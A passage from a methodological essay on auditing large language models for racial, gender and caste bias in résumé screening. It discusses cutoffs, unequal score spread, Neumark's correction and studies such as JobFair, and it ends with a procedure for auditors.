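Gaebler and colleagues found a racial gap that changed direction with the cutoff, though not in a name-swap test. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for Texas teaching jobs on a scale of 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often. When a 3 was enough, almost everyone passed, so the rates were nearly equal.

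The sample was small and the estimates imprecise, so part of the reversal may be chance. These applicants also differed in experience and interview answers, not just names. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity, the pattern hardly changed, so the names probably did not cause it. But the researchers could not rule out an effect of race, because models could still infer it fairly accurately from the redacted text.

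To isolate the effect of race and gender, Gaebler and colleagues created eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They tested eleven models that were current in July 2024. Their main analysis compared average ratings without a cutoff. In the final version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they conclude that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

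The article's supplemental material also applies cutoffs to the name-swap ratings. The differences in average ratings became gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates, and the gaps were largest at the highest cutoffs. Ceiling effects are a likely reason, at least for models that rarely give low ratings, because a low cutoff accepts nearly every candidate they rate.

The supplement also repeats the analysis of real applicants for all eleven models. The ratios of selection rates varied substantially between models, and Gaebler and colleagues attribute much of this to some models rating more severely than others. Almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule for at least one cutoff. Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at the top cutoff was zero. That result may be less bad than it looks, because one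 or two applicants can change the ratio completely when a model gives very few people the top rating.

### Counting the decisions that flip

Some auditors want to know which applicants lost out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes checking every decision separately. The software scores the applicant, replaces protected traits such as sex and race with a common baseline, and scores the applicant again. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, it flags the decision for human review. In one case, replacing these traits raised a rejected woman's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough for her to pass.

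Barach tested the method on two simple statistical models, not on language models. One predicted high incomes from census data, as a stand-in for hiring, and the other predicted low criminal risk. The software flagged 8.0% of the income decisions and 2.7% of the risk decisions. Only 0.9% of the income decisions were rejections that would have been acceptances under the baseline, so most of the flagged income decisions were for people whose traits had helped them.

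The results show how much flips depend on the cutoff. Barach measured how well different quantities ranked flipped income decisions above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The size of the score change reached 0.963. Distance from the cutoff reached 0.883, although it cannot show whether protected traits brought a score close to the cutoff. The share of the total influence on the score that came from protected traits, which ignores the cutoff, reached only 0.265.

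Barach concludes that an audit of individual decisions must take the cutoff into account. That is right if the goal is to find people whose outcomes changed. But a count of flips has the same weakness as a callback gap when used to measure a model's preference, because moving the cutoff to a range where few applicants score will reduce the count without changing the preference.

In a name-swap test at temperature zero, a discordant pair is a flip in Barach's sense. With sampling, some decisions will flip by chance, which makes flags harder to interpret. An auditor can instead report how much the name changes each application's chance of a yes, such as the 4.1-point difference between Emily and Lakisha in the earlier example.

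### The gap that applicants face

An employer who screens applicants with a model uses a cutoff, so a shift in score affects who gets an interview only if it moves someone across that cutoff. The gap at the cutoff is therefore the one that matters to applicants. Lippens makes a similar point about ChatGPT, whose scores separated candidates only between 50 and 80. An employer would have to choose a cutoff in that range, and every cutoff there put candidates without Dutch names at a disadvantage.

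This is a good reason to test with the cutoff the employer uses, but the gap also depends on how many applicants score close to that cutoff. If an auditor's invented résumés are stronger than those the employer usually receives, the measured gap can be too large or too small even with the correct model, prompt and cutoff.

Kessler and colleagues note that an employer may move the cutoff when it expands or reduces hiring. Suppose a firm uses the model with a shift of 0.3 logits and accepts half of its Black applicants. Its ratio of selection rates is 0.87. The next year it has fewer vacancies and accepts only a tenth of its Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.77. The firm now fails the four-fifths rule, although the model's preference has not changed. An auditor who had recorded the scores in the first year could have calculated the second year's ratio in advance, but one who had kept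 only the yes/no answers would have needed to make assumptions about the underlying scores.

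## Testing and correcting for unequal spread in language model data

A model's yes rates can differ between two names for at least three reasons. One name may shift every score by the same amount, scores may vary more under one name, or the model may respond less to qualifications under one name. Most audits of language models compare only averages, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. A few studies provide evidence about the spread of scores or the response to qualifications, but none shows conclusively which explanation is correct.

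### Gender labels and the spread of scores

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested directly for unequal spread. They took 300 real résumés, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed names and other signs of gender. They gave each résumé to ten models in three versions, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. The models scored every version from 0 to 10 at temperature zero.

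Wang and colleagues call a difference in average outcomes "level bias" and a difference in variance "spread bias". They consider level bias more serious because it consistently puts one group at a disadvantage, while spread bias only makes outcomes riskier. This holds for average scores, but once an employer applies a cutoff, spread bias can also consistently put one group at a disadvantage.

The researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score, with 1 as the best rank. They used permutation tests, which shuffle the gender labels many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Seven of the ten models ranked the female versions significantly higher in at least one industry. For finance résumés, GPT-4o gave female versions an average rank of 1.63 and male versions 2.07. The variance of the ranks did not differ significantly in any of the 30 tests,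 one for each model and industry.

However, ranks within a résumé are a poor guide to the variance of scores. Suppose a model gives a résumé of strength x a score of x with the male label, 0.9x with no label and 0.8x with the female label, and that half the résumés have positive strength and half negative. The male version ranks first on every strong résumé and last on every weak one, and the female version does the opposite. Both versions have an average rank of 2 and the same variance in rank, although the male scores are spread 25% more widely than the female scores.

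In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the raw scores, which can reveal a difference in spread. Again they found nothing significant, but each test used only 100 résumés. If the scores follow bell curves and the test treats male and female scores as unrelated samples, one standard deviation must be about 22% larger than the other for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. It must be about 42% larger at the much stricter level the researchers set because they ran so many tests.

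The p-values also suggest that the test is insensitive. All 30 lie between 0.09 and 0.70, but if the groups had equal variances, the p-values should be spread from 0 to 1. One possible reason is that the shuffling did not account for the pairing of male and female scores from the same résumé.

The result also covers only one source of variation. The prompt required the score before the justification, so the justification could not affect the score. A model that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

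### Large disagreements without wider spread

Nghiem and colleagues used a much larger sample, the 982,656 résumé summaries from four models introduced earlier. On average, summaries for the eight race and gender groups differed by less than one word in length, and by less than 0.01 in positive or negative tone on a scale from −1 to 1.

Names made more difference at the extremes. Nghiem and colleagues scored the sentence assessing the applicant's fit on how subjective its wording was and how much initiative it attributed to the applicant. They set a threshold that only 5% of reruns under the same name exceeded. Name swaps exceeded it more often than reruns did for the three open-weight models, but about equally often for GPT-4o-mini. When Llama assessed one applicant for a chief executive's job, the sentence scored 0.08 for initiative under an Asian woman's name and 0.90 under a Black man's.

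This may sound like unequal spread, but large disagreements between two names can occur when scores are equally spread under both. If A and B are the scores under the two names, σ is their common standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between them, then

variance of (A − B) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

A low correlation is enough to make the scores differ widely. If scores spread more widely under one group's names, that group would have the highest score on a résumé more often than the others, and also the lowest score more often. When Nghiem and colleagues had models rate applicants from the summaries, no group had the highest or lowest score disproportionately often. That is some evidence against unequal spread, at least for these summaries.

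Research on free text gives more reason to expect unequal spread. The 2025 survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* describes experiments by Lee and colleagues in which models wrote more uniformly about socially subordinate groups than about dominant ones, especially across racial groups. If a model's reasoning about Black applicants were also more uniform, their scores would vary less from run to run, and they would get fewer yeses at a high cutoff. But those experiments asked models to describe groups, and reasoning about a particular résumé probably leaves less room for variety.

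### The response to qualifications

Wang and colleagues also shortened the résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content and checked whether the gender gap changed with length. They did this to separate statistical from taste-based discrimination. But if a longer résumé makes a stronger case for the candidate, a changing gap also suggests that the model responds differently to qualifications under the two gender labels.

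They report no significant change for eight of the ten models, but that count depends on their very strict threshold. At the usual 5% level, the gap changed for six models, whereas chance alone would typically produce at most one such result in ten. Among those six, the women's advantage grew with résumé length for three and shrank for three. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the fitted gap falls from about 0.28 ranks with a tenth of the résumé to 0.13 with all of it. These changes are the best available sign that a demographic label can alter a model's response to a résumé's content. The sign is indirect because a longer résumé offers more information as well as more qualifications, and ranks are a crude measure.

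Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) collected data better suited to the question in *Monocultural Biases*. They asked ten open-weight models to choose which of two applicants to interview, and varied the race, gender and age suggested by one applicant's name and graduation year. They used 760 pairs of applicants, with eight demographic versions of each, and ran every prompt 20 times at temperature 1. They also measured how well each applicant's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy. In the finished versions of the models, match quality explained an average of 16.5% of the variation in callback rates, compared with 1.6% for demographics.

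However, they assume in their regressions that match quality has the same effect for every group. They report interactions among race, gender and age, but none between a demographic trait and match quality, so their results don't show whether names change the response to qualifications. They have released their prompts and code, so another researcher could rerun the models and add the missing terms.

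The experiment's format protects its main results from the variance objection. Both applicants come from the same pool, so an average applicant has an even chance of selection. If a model responded less strongly to one group's qualifications, that would hurt the group when its applicant was the better match and help it when its applicant was the worse one, and the two effects would roughly cancel over many pairs. Unequal spread is therefore unlikely to explain why the finished models chose applicants over 40 less often than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points.

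Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether models recognise the better of two résumés. They generated résumés that met every requirement in real job ads, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine models had to pick the better candidate or declare a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 picked correctly in about 90% of pairs that differed by one qualification and 99% of those that differed by three. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower, at 47% and 82%, mostly because it declared ties. The models overrated the weaker candidate at similar rates across demographic groups, though somewhat less often for White men.

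Despite these results, the models may respond more strongly to qualifications under some names than under others. Suppose a model scores résumés as x under one name and 0.8x under another, where x is positive for strong résumés and negative for weak ones. It will correctly rank any two résumés with the same name. When the names differ, it will favour the first name among strong résumés and the second among weak ones, so its errors can balance out in an overall rate.

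Individual cases suggest names may matter more once a résumé has gaps. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared Indian surnames associated with officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall effect on scores. However, GPT-OSS-120B gave Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy 85 out of 100 each for the same complete résumé, then 55 and 78 after the researchers removed two required qualifications. In another case, the surname from a disadvantaged group kept the higher score. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may be noise. They are still a good reason to test names on weakened résumés, since the complete résumé showed no difference between Nadar and Duraisamy.

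### What Neumark's correction would estimate

An auditor could apply Neumark's heteroskedastic probit to a model's yes/no answers, but the meaning of the result depends on how the model produces them. With one measured qualification x, the White yes rate reaches 50% at x = k/β and the Black yes rate reaches 50% at x = (k − γ)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives

γ/β = strength needed for a 50% yes rate under a White name − strength needed under a Black name

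The correction estimates how much stronger a résumé must be under one name than under the other to have a 50% chance of a callback. In most field experiments on employers, callback rates are far below 50%, so researchers have to infer how strong a résumé would need to be to reach that chance. An auditor of a language model can observe this directly by writing both stronger and weaker résumés. Finding the required strength for each name does not establish whether the difference is a constant penalty, as the correction assumes.

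#### When reasoning varies more under one name

The correction can work when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose its arguments move the logit up or down by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 under White names and 1 under Black names. Qualifications count equally under both, there is no penalty, and the model picks its final word at temperature zero. This is Neumark's model, with the arguments in place of hidden traits. Repeated runs on résumés one unit and half a unit below the cutoff would produce the same four yes rates as the earlier hand calculation, and the correction would again give a penalty of zero.

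If the effects of the arguments do not follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate depends on which résumés are used. In the earlier example with a sampled final word, the arguments moved the logit by 2 in either direction under one name and by 0.5 under the other. For résumés with average logits of −2 and −1, the yes rates are 25.9% and 38.9% under the first name, and 12.9% and 28.0% under the second. The true penalty is zero, but the correction gives a penalty of about 0.11 standard deviations against the second name. An analysis that assumed equal spreads would give a penalty of between 0.3 and 0.5.

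If the average logits are −1 and +1 instead, the yes rates lie symmetrically around 50%, and the same calculation gives exactly zero. Using résumés on both sides of the cutoff therefore protects the estimate from a wrong assumption about the shape of the noise, as long as the noise is symmetrical.

The noise may also depend on the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues found that large changes in wording after a name swap were generally less common when the résumé matched the job well. Neumark's basic model allows spread to differ by group but not by the strength of the application, so an auditor would need to extend it to allow for both.

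An auditor who can read the logit at the end of each run does not need to correct for unequal spread. For each résumé and name, the average logit over many runs measures the level, and the standard deviation measures the spread.

#### When the model samples a one-word answer

Sampling adds the same noise under every name, so the correction's usual explanation for unequal slopes, a difference in unobserved variance, cannot be right here. If the auditor has measured the qualifications fully and the yes rate rises more slowly with them under one name, the model is giving them less weight under that name.

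In this example, the model scores résumés as x under one name and 0.8x under the other, with a cutoff of 0.8. Its logit is the score minus the cutoff, and it samples at a temperature of 1.

| Strength of the résumé | Yes rate, first name | Yes rate, second name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The two names have the same yes rate at strength zero, a logit of −0.8, and the noise is equally wide for both. But one unit of strength raises the logit by 1.0 under the first name and by 0.8 under the second. A logistic version of the correction wrongly attributes this difference to noise 1.25 times as wide under the second name. It therefore multiplies the second name's logit at strength zero by 1.25, gets −1.0, and reports a penalty of 0.2 against that name.

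The reported 0.2 is the difference in the strength the two names need for an even chance, which is 1 for the second name and 0.8 for the first. But at a cutoff of −0.8, the first name needs −0.8 and the second needs −1, so the correction would report an advantage of 0.2 for the second name. This reversal comes only from moving the cutoff, since the model treats the names the same way in both tests.

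Ordinary logistic regression with a separate slope for each name is the better tool here. Allison's concern about comparing coefficients across groups was that researchers don't know whether the unobserved variation is equal. With a sampled one-word answer, the auditor knows that it is equal and can compare the slopes directly.

#### When the model always gives its likelier answer

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, and the slope test can completely fail to detect a weaker response to qualifications. Suppose the auditor records only part of what makes a résumé strong. Call the recorded part q, and let the rest follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model scores the total as before, but multiplies it by 0.8 under the second name.

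| | Cutoff 0.8, q = −1 | Cutoff 0.8, q = 1 | Cutoff −0.8, q = −1 | Cutoff −0.8, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 3.6% | 57.9% | 42.1% | 96.4% |
| Second name | 2.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 97.7% |

At the cutoff of 0.8, the first name's rate is 1.8 standard deviations below the 50% point for the weaker résumés and 0.2 above it for the stronger ones. The second name's rate is 2.0 below the 50% point for the weaker résumés and exactly at it for the stronger ones. Both rates rise by 2 standard deviations, so the slopes are equal, because multiplying every part of the score by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the cutoff from 0.8 to 1.

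The correction estimates equal spread and a penalty of 0.2 against the second name. At the cutoff of −0.8, it again estimates equal spread, but an advantage of 0.2 for that name. Neither result shows that the model responds less to qualifications under the second name, and a larger sample would make both wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

Results from sampling with incomplete records fall between these two examples. At a temperature of 1, with the same unrecorded variation, the second name's slope would be about 0.84 times the first name's instead of 0.8. As the temperature falls towards zero, the ratio rises towards 1. Equal slopes in yes/no data are therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless the auditor has recorded the scores or tried several cutoffs.

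### A procedure for auditors

To separate these explanations, a test can start with résumés of several known strengths. Castleman and colleagues' method produces seven levels, from résumés missing three required qualifications to résumés with three preferred ones added. Roy and colleagues used the same approach for 14 jobs and had 15 experts check the résumés. The average agreement score was 81%.

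The qualification levels must range widely enough to change some decisions. For one software job, MiniMax-M3 gave average scores of 59.5 to the résumé with three qualifications missing, 72.0 to the basic one and 81.2 to the one with three additions, but it shortlisted all three every time. Yes/no answers from that job contain no information about slopes, so an auditor would need weaker résumés or a more demanding job ad. The cutoff also has to be found separately for each model. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best predicted a yes ranged from 53 to 73 across four models.

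Every résumé should then appear under every name, because otherwise differences between résumés can look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and retested a subset of applications, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower than White names. But the subset had paired Black names with weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 on applications that both groups shared. An imbalance that grew with the strength of the résumé could also create a false difference in slopes.

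Using many names keeps one unusual name from determining the result. Bone and colleagues combined first names and surnames into about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender. Using several wordings or layouts of each résumé similarly keeps one version from determining the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models that were better at ranking candidates were not necessarily more stable when only the presentation changed. Each wording must appear under all the names.

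The auditor should record the model's probability of answering yes wherever the service provides it. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) notes that bias can appear in the probabilities without changing the final answer. When the model gives a one-word answer, a single reading of the probability gives more information than many repeated answers. When the model reasons first, the auditor should run every prompt repeatedly and record the probability, or a rating, at the end of each run. With twenty yes/no answers to one prompt, the estimate of a yes rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the auditor has to draw conclusions from many prompts together.

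#### Testing slopes and spread

To test whether the model responds equally to qualifications, the auditor can fit

score = a + b·q + g·R + h·(q × R)

where q is the designed strength of the résumé and R is 1 for a Black name and 0 for a White one. The score can be a logit or a rating. If h is zero, qualifications count equally under both. In the example with scores of x and 0.8x, b is 1 and h is −0.2. The coefficient g is the difference between the names at q = 0, so it changes if the auditor measures strength from a different starting point. When h is not zero, the auditor should report the difference at several strengths instead of quoting g as the penalty.

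A test of spread should use the fact that the scores come in pairs. If A and B are a résumé's scores under two names, then

covariance of (A − B) and (A + B) = variance of A − variance of B

The auditor can therefore plot the difference between each résumé's two scores against their average. A sloping line means that the variances differ, and a flat line above or below zero means that one set of scores is higher by a constant amount. If the two sets of scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9, 100 résumés are enough to detect a difference of about 9% in standard deviations at the 5% level. With the same number of résumés, a test that ignores the pairing can detect only differences of about 22% or more.

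This total spread includes both differences between résumés and differences between runs. The auditor can separate them by averaging each prompt's runs before testing the slope, then comparing the names' standard deviations across runs. Because answers about the same résumé or the same name are not independent, the auditor should compute margins of error by resampling whole résumés and whole names.

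Ratings near the ends of a scale can differ in spread between groups even if the model weighs qualifications equally. If a model already gives most résumés 8 or 9 out of 10, a preference for one group moves that group's scores closer to the maximum and narrows their spread. Researchers can avoid this problem by using logits or by choosing résumés that score near the middle of the scale.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities in their data. They recovered a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not distinguish a planted difference of 0.10 from zero. An auditor who wants to rule out unequal slopes should also plant a difference in slope, for instance by multiplying one group's recorded scores by 0.8 before running the analysis.

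#### Plotting the gap

The last step is to plot the callback gap against the strength of the résumé and against the cutoff. With ratings, the auditor can apply every cutoff to the same data. With yes/no answers, job ads that differ in how demanding they are can take the place of cutoffs. The direction of the gap then helps to identify the cause:

| Effect of the name | As résumés get stronger, at one cutoff | As the cutoff rises, for résumés of one recorded strength |
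|---|---|---|
| Constant shift in scores | The gap keeps its direction | The gap keeps its direction |
| More varied reasoning | It reverses at a yes rate of 50% | It reverses at a yes rate of 50% |
| Weaker response to qualifications, sampled one-word answer | It reverses where both names get the same logit | It keeps its direction |
| Weaker response to qualifications, temperature zero | It keeps its direction | It reverses |

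The third row assumes that the auditor has recorded everything that affects a résumé's strength, while the fourth assumes, as in the worked examples, that some of it is missing. A real model may combine several of these effects. For example, a constant penalty together with more varied reasoning moves the point of reversal away from 50%. The plot is therefore a guide to read alongside the tests of slope and spread.

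### When only yes or no is available

Some auditors cannot record scores. A company may sell a screening tool that returns only a decision, hides its reasoning and does not let customers change the prompt or the temperature. General-purpose services also impose limits. Vohra and Ravikiran could not turn off reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote an average of 327 reasoning tokens before each answer.

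If the auditor knows that the tool samples a single word without reasoning, ordinary logistic regression is still the right choice. If the tool may reason first, its noise could differ between names. The auditor can use repeated runs to measure how fast the yes rate rises with qualifications under each name, but this won't settle whether the noise differs, because a slower rise could mean either noisier reasoning or less weight on qualifications. The heteroskedastic probit is then the only way to divide the gap between names into a level effect and a variance effect, and it depends on the same assumption as it does for human employers, that qualifications get equal weight under both names.

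The auditor can still improve on a typical field experiment. Including résumés on both sides of the 50% point makes the estimate depend less on the shape of the noise. Using several separate qualifications lets the auditor run Neumark's overidentification test. Repeating the analysis for lenient and demanding jobs can catch some of the proportional differences in weight that this test misses, because a constant penalty should not become an advantage when only the cutoff changes.

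It also makes sense to report the results twice, once assuming equal weights and unequal noise, and once assuming equal noise and unequal weights. If the penalty differs in size or direction between the two, the yes/no answers are not enough to determine which result is right.

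## What existing hiring audits of language models can and cannot show

Researchers who audit language models have largely overlooked Heckman and Siegelman's critique. In December 2026, three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no audit of a language model that cites their work or applies Neumark's correction, though such audits may have been published elsewhere. The closest match, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), is a résumé audit of human employers. Its model of callbacks allows for noise in employers' evaluations and contains parameters that a correspondence study cannot estimate separately.

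Readers therefore have to judge whether unequal spread or the choice of cutoff could explain an audit's result. That depends on the output format, the strength of the applications, how often the model's output is yes, and whether its outputs are random. Four audits from 2026 differ on all these points.

### A reversal between models with different callback rates

Gao and colleagues conclude that racial bias in hiring decisions changed direction between generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, or seven after correcting for the number of models tested.

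The table shows seven of the fourteen models. A plus sign means White names did better. The differences in logits are calculated from the published callback rates, which are rounded.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap in points | Difference in logits | Pairs with different answers | Share of those favouring the White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +0.26 | 5.8% | 68% |
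| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.12 | 15.2% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.01 | 11.7% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.04 | 5.6% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.01 | 7.4% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.03 | 2.3% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.07 | 5.9% | 36% |

The sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because callback rates differ. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in percentage points, but GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted nearly everyone, has a gap twice as large as Llama's in logits. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than White applicants. In percentage points, its gap matches the one that Kline and colleagues found at large American firms, but in logits it is about twice as large.

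If scores varied more under Black names in every model, lenient models would favour White names and strict ones would favour Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern, which could not arise if every model only shifted scores for Black names by the same amount. If scores follow a bell curve, a spread about 10% wider under Black names would produce GPT-3.5-turbo's whole gap, and a spread nearly 50% wider would produce Llama's.

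A single difference in spread cannot explain the results for all the models. GLM-5.1 accepted 65% of applicants and still favoured Black names, which unequal spread could explain only if the model's scores varied less under those names. Qwen3.5 accepted almost exactly half, where unequal spread has very little effect, so its scores would have to vary at least twice as much under Black names, which is implausible.

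The published results cannot settle the matter for the other models, because Gao and colleagues do not report callbacks by the strength of the candidate. They did vary the fictitious candidates' schools, grades and work histories, so they could use the existing answers to check whether each model's gap reverses between strong and weak résumés.

A simpler weakness of the claim about generations is that it rests on one old model. That model was also the most lenient of the fourteen, so it differs from the others in more than age. When Gaebler and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for ratings of teaching applicants, it scored women and non-White applicants higher, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found.

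A model's callback rate can also change for no obvious reason. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the comparison by race and 45% in the comparison by gender, although both used the same prompt and job postings. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What discordant pairs reveal

GPT-5.4-mini, like GPT-oss-120b, had almost no racial gap because differences favoring White names and differences favoring Black names nearly cancelled out. Only the White name succeeded in 871 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black name in 904, a net difference of 33 pairs. But the two names received different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than the 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

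Some of the changes may be server noise. Particular names may matter for reasons unrelated to race, as the name Greg Baker did in Young and Matthews's medical cases. Race may also help an applicant for some jobs and hurt them for others, which would happen if the model responded less to qualifications under one group's names.

Two inexpensive controls would narrow this down. The first is to measure the noise floor, and the second is to replace Emily with another White woman's name to see how often the answer changes when race stays the same. If it also changed in about 7% of those pairs, the 1,775 discordant pairs would be weak evidence that race affects the answer.

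At temperature zero, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the Black name in 443 pairs, almost a third of the discordant pairs. This could not have happened if every Black name lowered the score by the same amount and the answers contained no noise. The average gap is real, but either the effect of the name varies from case to case, the answers contain some noise, or both.

The size of a gap depends on how often names change the answer and on how one-sided the changes are. Llama-3.1-8B's gap is more than four times Gemma-4-31B's because Llama's answers changed far more often, even though Gemma's discordant pairs are more one-sided. An auditor who reports only the gap leaves out how stable each model's answers are.

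### A null result from twelve profiles

In Martin Lukk's FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal between answer formats in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field, they presented each of 12 profiles under 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons, which covered three fields, three formats and four groups, was significant after correction for multiple tests.

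In the yes/no format, the models shortlisted 56% of job applicants. At that rate, a preference should be easy to detect if many applications are near the cutoff. The gap in shortlisting rates between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

That precision is misleading. Five models each judged 120 applications per race, giving 600 decisions per race, so one changed decision moves the gap by 0.17 points. A single changed decision would produce both the estimated gap and its standard error. The 56% rate must therefore combine profiles that the models almost always accepted with profiles they almost always rejected.

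The yes/no test had hardly any borderline profiles, so it could easily miss a modest preference. Gao and colleagues tested models on thousands of job ads and résumés, and the names affected between 2% and 15% of the models' decisions.

The ratings are more informative because they do not depend on a cutoff. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction. If applications were spread along a bell curve, a shift of this size would produce a callback gap of about 1.4 percentage points at a 56% yes rate.

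Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Vohra and Ravikiran estimate that it rated Black names 0.03 standard deviations higher, with an interval that reaches zero. If ratings follow a bell curve, this would mean a callback gap of about 1.2 percentage points near a 50% yes rate, close to the 1.04 points that Gao and colleagues found. The two audits are consistent with the same small preference, although one reports a null result and the other a significant gap.

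Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a chosen margin. They used the effects published in FairFund-Bench as margins (0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions). In hiring, their results limit any effect to 0.084 points and 0.052 positions, which is below the published effects but doesn't show that there is no effect. They added most of the ranking data after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the published size.

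They tested their method by planting disparities in the triage rankings, but did not check whether the yes/no hiring test could detect a planted bias. Their results therefore give less reassurance about hiring decisions.

How to interpret a null result also depends on whether the models recognise what the names are meant to signal. Keita and colleagues gave four other models an honorific and a full name and asked for the person's race, with "cannot tell" as an option. The models identified 46% of the Black names as Black and 30% of the White names as White. Vohra and Ravikiran did not run such a check.

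### Rankings and list position

Vohra and Ravikiran mixed four levels of application quality in each set to make the rankings informative. Every race appeared equally often at each level and in each place on the list. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18). This standardised effect was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the difference was too uncertain to establish which was larger.

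List position could not favour a race in the balanced design. An audit that always put the White candidate first would add the advantage of being listed first to any racial gap. That advantage is larger than the 0.067-position penalty that FairFund-Bench reported.

If a model responded less strongly to one group's qualifications, the difference would mostly cancel out in the average, both in this design and in Bone and colleagues', where the model chooses between two applicants. Comparing the races at each quality level would reveal the difference, but Vohra and Ravikiran report only averages.

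Their 36 null results on answer formats are also weaker evidence than they seem. In hiring, the Black–White gap in ratings differed from the gap in rankings by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which includes a reversal as large as the one FairFund-Bench reported. They also allowed ties, whereas FairFund-Bench forced models to put candidates in order, and they acknowledge that forcing an order may have caused part of the reversal.

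### Choosing between two candidates

A model that must pick one of two candidates does not need an absolute cutoff. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models this way in 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. The candidates in each pair had different qualifications, and their résumés stated their gender, race and disability status, so this was not a name-swap test. The models ran at their default settings, which generally add some randomness through sampling.

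Wang, Shen and Thaler pooled the 20 models that had received further training after learning to predict text. They estimate that a woman would beat an otherwise identical man 53.0% of the time, a Black candidate would beat an identical White one 52.0% of the time, and a disabled candidate would beat an identical non-disabled one 48.3% of the time.

Unequal spread cannot explain these preferences in the way it can explain a callback gap. Suppose candidates 1 and 2 have qualifications X₁ and X₂ and hidden traits with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and neither faces a penalty. If the traits follow bell curves around the same average, then

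chance that candidate 1 wins = Φ(β(X₁ − X₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

When the candidates' qualifications are equal, the chance is 50%, whatever the spreads are and whether both candidates are weak or both are strong.

This protection applies only to choices between two candidates. Selecting a small share of a large pool sets a high cutoff, so unequal spread matters again. Suppose an employer interviews the top tenth of a large pool made up equally of both groups, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 as in the earlier example. Applicants in the more varied group would have a 14.4% chance of an interview, compared with 5.6% in the other group. A model that passes a two-candidate test could therefore still produce a gap when it picks a shortlist from hundreds.

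Wang, Shen and Thaler compare their results with ratios of callback rates from field experiments. Exactly half the candidates succeed in a forced choice, so base rates complicate this comparison, as they do Lippens's comparison with recruiters.

#### Qualifications that count differently

Wang, Shen and Thaler measured every candidate's qualifications and tested whether they counted differently by group. One standard deviation of general skill raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for White men without a disability. Being Black added 0.12 to that effect, making it about 60% larger. Work experience counted about 2% more for Black candidates, while education, grades and technical skills showed no significant difference.

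Unequal noise is a poor explanation for this pattern because it would change the reward for every qualification in the same proportion, which is the idea behind Neumark's overidentification test. Both candidates are also part of the same decision, so the same randomness affects the weight of each one's qualifications. The pattern is more direct evidence than JobFair's results with shortened résumés that a demographic label can change how a model responds to qualifications.

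The result for skills has another possible explanation, though. Wang, Shen and Thaler appear to have standardised skills across all occupations. If models favour Black candidates more in highly skilled occupations, that could look like a greater reward for individual skill. Standardising skills within each occupation would separate the two.

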